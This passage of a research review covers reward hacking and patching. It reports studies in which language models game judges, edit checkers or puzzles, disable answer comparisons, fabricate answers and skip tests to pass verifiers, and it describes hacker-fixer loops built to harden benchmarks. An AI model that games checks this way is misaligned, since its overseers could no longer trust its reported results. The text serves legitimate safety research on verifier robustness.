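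On the 32 historical systems, the trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that the authorities later closed. Much of this ability predated the training. When Liu and colleagues sampled the same number of plans from the untrained model, without showing it any patches, the plans covered 53.75% of the loopholes. Many of these loopholes are public knowledge, and the model had probably read about some of them. On the fictional systems, where that knowledge helps less directly, the untrained model found 60.6% of the planted loopholes and the trained model found only 52.1%.

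A third method showed the untrained model the growing list of patches but never updated its weights, and the model found only 42.81% of the historical loopholes. Without training, it kept writing plans much like its first ones, even after seeing the patches.

Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in the scoring by factors of up to 20. This delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. The penalties were for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, not for using a loophole. A strategy that avoids those outcomes is not penalized at any multiplier, so the result is little evidence about a penalty aimed at the exploit itself. Changes to the training method did not help much either. In three of the systems, the most effective change was making the model's output less random, which lowered the share of loopholes found from 70% to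 57%.

For five of the historical systems, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each system and kept finding new ones until the end, although the best scores mostly came early. In the drug patent and credit card systems, later strategies used the same mechanism as earlier ones, reworded to fit the new rules. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the patches, which a model had also written. Many of the patches prohibited the visible way of scoring points without fixing the underlying weakness.

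These two systems fit nearest unblocked strategy well, since the mechanism hardly changed. They also confirm that a patch fails when it leaves the reason for an exploit in place. But in the last of the 100 rounds, none of the model's plans complied with the accumulated rules in four of the five systems, and only 17% did in the fifth. The patches may have blocked nearly every exploit the model could still find. But the loop doesn't check that honest plans still pass, so the patches may instead have become so broad that hardly any plan could comply.

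### Predicting the next exploit

SocioHack shows that new exploits follow old ones, but Liu and colleagues did not try to predict which exploit would come next. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, from November 2026, tests such predictions. The researchers trained a small language model on math problems, with other models judging its answers. Some judges accept certain answers that contain no mathematics, such as a bare claim that the answer is correct. The study covers 14 known patterns of this kind.

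On its own, the model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore planted them in its earlier training at different rates, making some common and leaving others rare. Before reinforcement learning began, they recorded each pattern's exposure, which is its frequency times the judge's acceptance rate.

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest judge acceptance rate in six of those runs and the highest frequency in the model's outputs in two, but in five it ranked highest on neither measure. The researchers also set up six runs with only two planted patterns, where one pattern had higher exposure and the other scored higher on one of exposure's two factors. Exposure predicted the result correctly in all six.

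Four more runs imitated a patch by automatically rejecting one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the winning exploit in three of them, and acceptance rate in none. But in two of the four, the rejected pattern was the one the judge accepted most often, which had not taken hold originally, and the same exploit won as before. Only the other two runs blocked an exploit that had succeeded. In one, the exploit with the next-highest exposure replaced it, as predicted, but in the other, the replacement ranked third in exposure. Blocking the successful exploits delayed the takeover by only 10 and 20 training steps, in runs of 300.

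The wrong prediction has a likely explanation. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem and reinforces it only if it does better than their average. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the model's ordinary starting answers, so using the pattern brought almost no advantage. The researchers tried a refined score that allows for this:

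*p*(*a* − *q*)/√(*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *p* is how often the model produces the pattern, *a* is how often the judge accepts it and *q* is how often the judge accepts the model's starting answers. By this score the actual winner ranked second instead of third.

In six of these runs, a second exploit took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. The same rule explains this. Early on, the average acceptance rate is low, so the exploit that collects rewards fastest spreads first. Once it fills most of the answers, the average rises toward its own acceptance rate, and only an exploit with a higher rate can still gain. In one pair of runs, the judge accepted the first exploit 61% of the time and the second 90%. The second exploit took hold 20 steps after the first in one run, but in the other it had already disappeared from the model's answers, so training could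 not reinforce it.

If "nearest" means easiest to reach, these results support the claim for the first exploit in a run. They also support it for the replacement after a patch, but on only two cases. The exploit that dominates later depends more on its score than on how easy it is to reach. The study doesn't test whether the replacement resembles the blocked exploit. All 14 patterns are answers without any mathematical work, so any two would look broadly similar.

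Exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the model could solve once or twice in eight attempts. On these, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, and each accepted exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much as on easy problems. On easy problems, honest answers earned most of the reward, and even patterns with high exposure failed to spread. A patch may therefore hold better when the model has a good honest alternative. This fits the heroin example, in which the AI would have kept using jokes after discovering cocaine if jokes had scored higher.

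### Repairing verifiers against models told to cheat

The exploits in SocioHack and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* spread through training. Other researchers instead tell a model to cheat. This shows only that an exploit exists, but it tests a patch severely because the model deliberately looks for a way around it.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, first told frontier models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks and found exploits in 323 of them. Many tasks had several unrelated exploits. One task was to set up a virtual display, but a model could pass by faking the software, the running process or the program that reports the display's settings. Patching any one of these exploits left the other two open.

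The researchers then had one model attack a verifier and another repair it, round after round. They tested the repairs with a stronger model that couldn't read the verifier's code. On KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast programs for graphics processors, they gave this model 15 exploit strategies that other people had published. Its success rate fell from 62% before the repairs to 0% afterward. When they gave it no strategies, the rate fell from 76% to 0%.

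The final verifier also rejected every honest solution, because the researchers had checked each repair against a single reference solution, which didn't use a standard method that most honest solutions rely on. After they had a model relax two of the defenses, 98% of the stronger model's honest attempts passed, as many as before the repairs, and the attacks still failed. But the attacker inside the loop, which could read the verifier's code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. The 0% therefore applies only to known exploits and to attackers who can't see the verifier.

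On Terminal Bench, a collection of varied command-line tasks, the same approach worked much less well. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of published exploit ideas fell only from 50% to 39%. Attacks without hints succeeded 17% of the time, down from 39%, but honest solutions also passed less often, 65% of the time instead of 76%. Some of the tasks could not be fixed by repairing the verifier. One required securely erasing a file, which leaves the same visible result in the test environment as ordinary deletion.

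Zeng and colleagues improved on this in October 2026 by adding a step before the loop. They moved the verifier to a separate environment that the agent can't modify and copied over only the files needed for grading. The table gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5's success rate when told to cheat, first with published exploits as hints and then with access to the verifier's code. SETA is a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks.

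| Tasks | Attacker's information | Before | After isolation | After up to 15 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | Published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Terminal Bench | Verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| KernelBench | Published exploits | 67.9% | 3.8% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Verifier's code | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| SETA | Published exploits | 98.7% | 39.1% | 15.9% |
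| SETA | Verifier's code | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |

Isolation provided most of the protection against known exploits. When Zeng and colleagues ran the repair loop on Terminal Bench without isolation, published exploits still succeeded 82% of the time. Isolation takes away the agent's access to the verifier, so every exploit that needs that access fails, including ones nobody has described. The later repairs fixed only particular weaknesses, and an attacker who could read the code still got around them most of the time. On Terminal Bench, this attacker's success rate fell to 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen, with later rounds helping less.

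In one coding task, the attacker disabled the function that compared the program's answers with the correct ones. The fixer added a separate comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that too. When the fixer built the comparison into the tests themselves, the attacker exploited other weaknesses by fabricating answers, skipping tests and ending the run early. The second exploit closely resembled the first, as nearest unblocked strategy predicts, but the later ones were less similar. Claude Opus 5 then failed in all three attempts on the final version.

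Some of these exploits emerged only because the fixer had blocked earlier ones. To see how much that mattered, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated verifier in advance and repaired it once against all of them. Both methods used the same kind of checks to protect honest solutions. The attacker who could read the code succeeded 83.3% of the time after the single repair, compared with 63.1% after repeated rounds.

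A grader that reads essays is harder to isolate, because the exploit is in the answer itself. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied scoring rubrics that a model writes for open-ended medical, legal and financial questions. An adversary was told to write an answer that scored as well as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer didn't outscore the useless one by a clear margin, a repair step added criteria that favored the honest answer.

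In one training run, the adversary found a new exploit after the first patch in 247 of 293 cases (84%). The repairs still reduced what it gained by cheating. When Dai and colleagues screened new tasks before training, the original rubrics scored the useless answer an average of 0.43 higher than the honest one, on a scale where 1 is full marks. After the repairs, the gap was 0.01, and the honest answer scored higher on 33% of the tasks, up from 0.1%. The researchers kept a repair only if a fresh attack did worse against it, so chance variation between attacks would have produced some of this drop.

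They also tested whether the repairs helped a model trained on these rubrics without being told to cheat. Adding the adversary and the repairs raised its score on a separate medical benchmark from 0.506 to 0.533. The repairs were thus worthwhile even though they rarely left a rubric without exploits.

### Patches applied during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested a method called Dynalize, which patches a reward while a model is training on it. The reward came from a reward model trained on people's preferences. They ran one version of the experiment on counseling conversations and another on short stories. Every five training steps, another model checked a sample of responses for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and wrote at most one new penalty. A judge then subtracted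 half a point from a response's reward for each active penalty that applied to it.

Without penalties, the reward kept rising while quality fell. On a counseling benchmark scored from 1 to 6, the model peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 late in training. By then about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", and in the other version of the experiment almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, the counseling model peaked at 3.92 and was still at 3.84 late in training, and the stories improved similarly. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of a penalty, while the most common ones became much less frequent but never disappeared completely.

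The system still kept adding penalties, 20 of them in the counseling run, the last at step 187 of 200. At step 25 it penalized padding a suggestion with unrequested scientific explanation. At steps 57, 102, 162 and 177 it added four more penalties for slightly different kinds of lecturing, although a separate check was supposed to drop any proposal that an active penalty already covered. The penalized model may have moved each time to the nearest kind of lecture still allowed, as in the happiness example, or the model that wrote the penalties may have identified one part of an old habit after another. A run without the first of these penalties would help distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers didn't report one.

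They also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 examples in which the better response had none of the habits on their list, retrained the model, and started over. Again the reward rose while quality first improved and then declined. Baldo and colleagues describe the new habits as mostly different from the earlier ones, but at least six of the 15 new penalties have close counterparts on the old list, including those for asking several questions at once and repeating what the person has just said. Another new habit, a sign-off of only a word or two, was close to the opposite of the old padding. The similar habits may be substitutes, or the retraining may not have removed the original preferences. The second explanation is plausible because the new reward model predicted human choices hardly any better than the old one, with 78.6% correct instead of 78.5%.

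A penalty can be much more precise when the designers can specify exactly what they value, a situation that Yudkowsky's third precondition excludes. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the file that contained the puzzle and the file that checked the answer, so they could pass by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or changing the checker. A hidden program compared each answer with the original puzzle, so the researchers knew exactly when a model had cheated. A penalty that used this program would catch every exploit, whatever form it took.

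The models were rewarded only for passing the check they could edit. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained the models that hadn't cheated on 15,599 worked solutions, about 1.2% of which were cheats, before reinforcement learning. Several of these models learned to cheat, and one eventually cheated in 96% of its answers.

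That model almost always changed the checker. One of the two models that had learned to cheat without the worked solutions always changed the puzzle instead. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the cheats in the worked solutions taught a particular way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. If so, patching only the checker might stop the first model for a while but not affect the second. The nearest exploit would then depend on what a model has seen before as well as on the verifier.

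### Whether patches work better in narrow domains

If Yudkowsky's preconditions are right, patches should succeed in narrow domains, where designers can check every option, and fail in rich ones. The results of the first hacker-fixer study seem to fit this prediction. Known exploits fell to 0% on KernelBench, where all the tasks share one verifier that does much the same job each time. They fell by only 11 percentage points on Terminal Bench, where the tasks are far more varied.

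But much more work also went into the shared verifier. Repairs that one task's fixer made could spread to all the others, and the final verifier for the task Zhong and colleagues tested combined repairs from 13 other tasks and none of its own. The amount of work that went into each verifier could therefore explain the difference just as well as the narrowness of the domain could. In the later study by Zeng and colleagues, the order was reversed for attackers who could read the code, who succeeded 81.1% of the time on KernelBench and 63.1% on Terminal Bench.

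KernelBench isn't narrow in Yudkowsky's sense. Its tasks resemble one another, but the agent may submit almost any program, and nobody can list all the ways a program might interfere with a timer or a test. Isolation narrows the domain in that sense by reducing what the agent can affect, and it was also the most effective patch against known exploits. In open-ended writing, where designers can't list the options or say exactly what they want, the adversary found a new exploit after 84% of first patches, and the counseling run was still producing new penalties near its end.

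A verifier can also be robust without a narrow domain. One of the judges in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* accepted each of the 14 planted patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no exploit took hold in any run that used it, even though the model could write any text. None of the known patterns earned enough reward with that judge to spread, but the runs may have been too short, or the model too weak, to find others.

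None of these studies varied the richness of a domain while keeping everything else the same, but Countdown-Code could be adapted to do so. A model that can submit only an arithmetic expression has few enough options for a designer to check them all. Researchers could then let the same model edit the puzzle, the checker or both. At each level of access, they would patch every exploit that became common and count how many new ones appeared.

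## Experiments on what harder optimization selects

Researchers test edge instantiation by keeping the proxy fixed and optimizing it harder, whereas the experiments on patches change the verifier and observe how the optimizer responds. Most edge instantiation experiments measure whether the true value falls as the proxy score rises. Fewer measure whether the highest-scoring outputs are extreme in features the proxy leaves out.

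### A reward model in place of human judges

Researchers had often seen language models get worse when optimized too hard against a learned reward, but measuring the effect carefully took more human ratings than they could afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model. They scored pairs of answers with this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

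They optimized by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The researchers measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score *R*, counted from the original model's average, closely followed two curves:

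- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

A larger α means a larger early gain, and a larger β means that the gain turns into a loss sooner. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, values chosen here only for illustration, it gives these results:

| Candidates *n* | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
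| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The first ten candidates provide most of the benefit. Increasing the number from 148 to 60,000 then loses about a third of the benefit, and the score doesn't return to its starting level until about 24 million candidates. The score falls slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

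Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the model much farther from the original for the same gain, so *d* can't be used to compare the two methods.

Results for individual questions were less orderly than the averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55, slightly more than the sponge. The gold model is therefore a proxy too, and the curves measure how far one reward model departs from another. Gao and colleagues listed the gap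 between the gold labels and what people want as the main limitation of their study.

Independent, normally distributed errors alone would not have lowered the gold score. The researchers therefore thought it fell mostly because optimization produced answers unlike the proxy's training data, which the proxy scored less reliably. They did not measure how unusual the answers were, so the curves are evidence that the proxy and gold scores diverged, but not that the answers were extreme.

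### Does capability make it worse?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and came with a new kind of behavior.

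In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged the car they controlled onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Suppose that 20 highway cars slow from 20 to 18 meters per second when another car merges. If it merges and all 21 cars travel at 18, the average is 18. If it stops on the ramp, the others stay at 20 and the average is 400/21, or about 19. Stopping therefore earns more reward, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

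True reward did not fall with network size for the other four proxies. One of them rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so they scored more points, which was the true goal. However, a proxy that works under one kind of added optimization can still fail under another. For a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did.

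Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases where optimization did damage. A designer who checked only that correlation would have approved those proxies.

Studies of language models have found different effects of size. When Gao and colleagues replaced a model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, stronger judges rejected about 39% of newly earned credit early in training and about 25 percentage points more by the end. But Beigi and colleagues found that in one of their environments, the rate of reward hacking rose from 48% at 7 billion parameters to 65% at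 14 billion.

The kind of training may matter more than model size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks. R1-Zero, which was trained with more reinforcement learning, used exploits far more often.

### When the true value falls, and when it doesn't

In best-of-*n* sampling, the quality of the answers with the highest proxy scores matters more as *n* grows. If the top 1% of a model's answers by proxy score are bad, the chance of selecting one of them is about 10% with 10 candidates, 63% with 100 and over 99.99% with 1,000. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward changes direction at most once as *n* grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.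 Whether it ever falls therefore depends on the proxy.

Some recent experiments show a fall without relying on a gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model make several attempts at questions with known answers, used a reward model to select one attempt per question, and counted how many of the selected answers were correct. On grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 attempts. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of harder reasoning problems from other fields, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

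The quality of the verifier can determine whether performance falls during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares two training runs on medical questions that differed only in the verifier, the model that checked answers against a list of criteria. The weak verifier agreed with a panel of stronger judges on about 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%. With the weak verifier, performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, performance was still rising at the last checkpoint.

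In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers deliberately introduced a flaw by adding a bonus to the judge's score for a chosen feature: certain words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or the model's praise for its own answer. Reward hacking appeared in six of eight runs. In the other two, the favored feature may have been too rare for the model to find in time.

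In the runs on medical questions, the damage varied with the planted bonus. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bonus. It scored 44.4 with a bonus for certain words, 43.2 with one for blessings and 36.1 with one for self-praise. Only the self-praise bonus left the model clearly worse than before training. With the other two, it missed most of the improvement that training could have provided, which is a milder result than edge instantiation suggests.

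Many of these studies use a stronger AI judge to estimate true value, and that judge may have its own biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias moves a judge's whole curve up or down, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. But a bias that depends on the answers can do this. For example, if the stronger judge dislikes long answers more than people do, and training makes answers longer, its scores will fall too far. The experiments with exact answers avoid this problem.

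### Are the selected outputs extreme?

Length is the easiest feature to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted them too. Smaller models relied more on length. But excessive length did not fully explain the curve's rise and fall, which remained and may have become worse when the researchers added a correction for length to the training objective.

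Length also differs from the neglected variables in Russell's observation because reward models often reward it. Wang and colleagues describe wordiness and flattery as surface features that keep their influence when training compresses many human judgments into a single score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Constant apologizing is a response to something the proxy wrongly rewards, whereas edge instantiation in Russell's sense requires a loss in something the proxy ignores.

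*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides some evidence of that kind of loss, even in training with the strong verifier. The criteria were mostly about whether an answer mentioned particular things. Training made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who rated the answers as a whole preferred the original. The more complete answers tended to be longer and to contain more factual claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong. This resembles the tradeoff that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyzed, in which the machine sacrifices attributes missing from its proxy. However, completeness was only correlated with lower quality, and accuracy declined without approaching its minimum.

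Yu and colleagues used a more general measure of unusualness. They trained a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network's error is larger for unfamiliar answers, so they subtracted a multiple of it from the reward as a penalty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each answer was chosen from 512 attempts by the reward alone, the reward minus the penalty, or the penalty alone. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems.

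| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tests, so many of the wrong answers with high rewards must have been atypical by this measure. On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward worked best. These results are good evidence that hard selection favors unusual outputs, but an output can be unusual by this measure and still be an ordinary mistake, far less extreme than a molecular smiley face. In one example, the answer with the highest reward out of 1,000 was a wordy, incorrect solution that ignored the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place.

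A habit can also be extreme in its frequency. The word "galactic" isn't strange in a single story, but the model that Baldo and colleagues trained put it in almost every story. A person would have to read many of the stories to notice. But researchers usually identify such habits only after seeing the outputs.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that too much training can make a model wordy, flattering or rigid even when no reward hacking can be measured.

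The clearest physical extremes come from simulations, such as the car on the ramp, which reached the lowest possible speed. In the 1990s, the computer artist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures for speed over the ground, and some became tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 firsthand accounts of surprising results from across machine learning, including an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations within a video game to feign success. These cases show that optimizers find such solutions, but they don't show how often.

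One of the 26 accounts describes a harmless extreme. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that broke a rule Go players learn as children, and some observers thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game.

None of these studies compared tradable and untradable features named in advance, which would be the most direct test.

### Measures that limit over-optimization

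**Stopping early** avoids the fall in true reward but does not fix the proxy's flaw. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy score usually keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues calculate the best stopping point for best-of-*n* from a sample of answers with known true rewards. If the proxy is wrong from the start, it is best not to optimize at all.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers while it can see the grading criteria, and the researchers check how probable the same answers would be if it couldn't. The difference between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns what the criteria require. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores.

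**A penalty for leaving the original model's behavior** worked like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, with or without the penalty. The penalty made the model settle sooner but didn't raise the best gold score, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings. *PIRA* (2025) adds that such limits often leave some of the model's potential unused. The penalty on atypical answers did better, raising peak accuracy on grade-school math from 79.3% to 82.6% and cutting the later drop from 7.7 points to 1.5. However, 512 attempts are too few to tell what would happen with a million.

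**More preference data** postpones the fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 candidates. They derived a limit on the average gain from any method that learns from *M* comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of *K*:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

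where σ is the spread of true rewards and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With *M* = 300,000 and *p* = 0.001, the limit stops rising at a divergence of about 6.4, which best-of-*n* reaches with about 1,600 candidates. Ten times as much data would support about ten times as many candidates.

In their experiments, the peak gold score grew in line with √(log *M*), as the theory predicts. √(log *M*) grows very slowly, rising by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. For the smallest proxies, log *M* fitted about as well.

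**Retraining the reward model** on the optimized model's new answers also helps for a while. Gao and colleagues predicted from their reinforcement learning curve that dividing the same optimization into *k* rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add β*d* log *k* to the gold score. Going from one round to two would then add 0.69β*d*, but going from three to four would add only 0.29β*d*. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and over-optimization never disappeared.

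**Ensembles** combine the scores of several reward models. *PIRA* describes their protection as partial. An ensemble can cancel errors that its members don't share. If three reward models each have an independent 1% chance of overrating a given bad answer, the chance that all three overrate it is one in a million. But if they all learned from the same data to prefer long answers, combining them doesn't remove that preference.

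**An exact proxy** removes the effect, but only for what it measures. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and a perfect checker picks a correct answer whenever there is one. Accuracy after *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.8^*n*, which is 89% for ten attempts and never falls as *n* grows. But a checker of final answers is an incomplete proxy for someone who also needs to trust the explanation. Wang and colleagues note that such a checker ignores the reasoning, so a model can earn full reward by guessing and inventing a justification.

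### How far these optimizers searched

Best-of-60,000 sampling is unlikely to find an answer that the original model would give less than once in 60,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning can go further, because each step makes new outputs likely enough to try, but it still builds on what the model has already produced. The agents in the Arbital stories choose among all the plans open to a superintelligence, including plans that no present model would write down. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Pan and colleagues found sudden shifts, which are another reason not to extend a smooth trend to much more capable systems.

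Most of these tasks also limit how bad a result can be. A wrong answer to a math problem scores zero however bizarre it is, so accuracy can't show whether harder optimization leads to the unlimited losses that are possible in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

The experiments don't show that the problem must grow, either. Most of them strengthen the optimizer but leave the proxy unchanged, while developers usually improve both. When Gao and colleagues enlarged the proxy and kept the language model fixed, β fell steadily, so it took more optimization to make the gold score fall.
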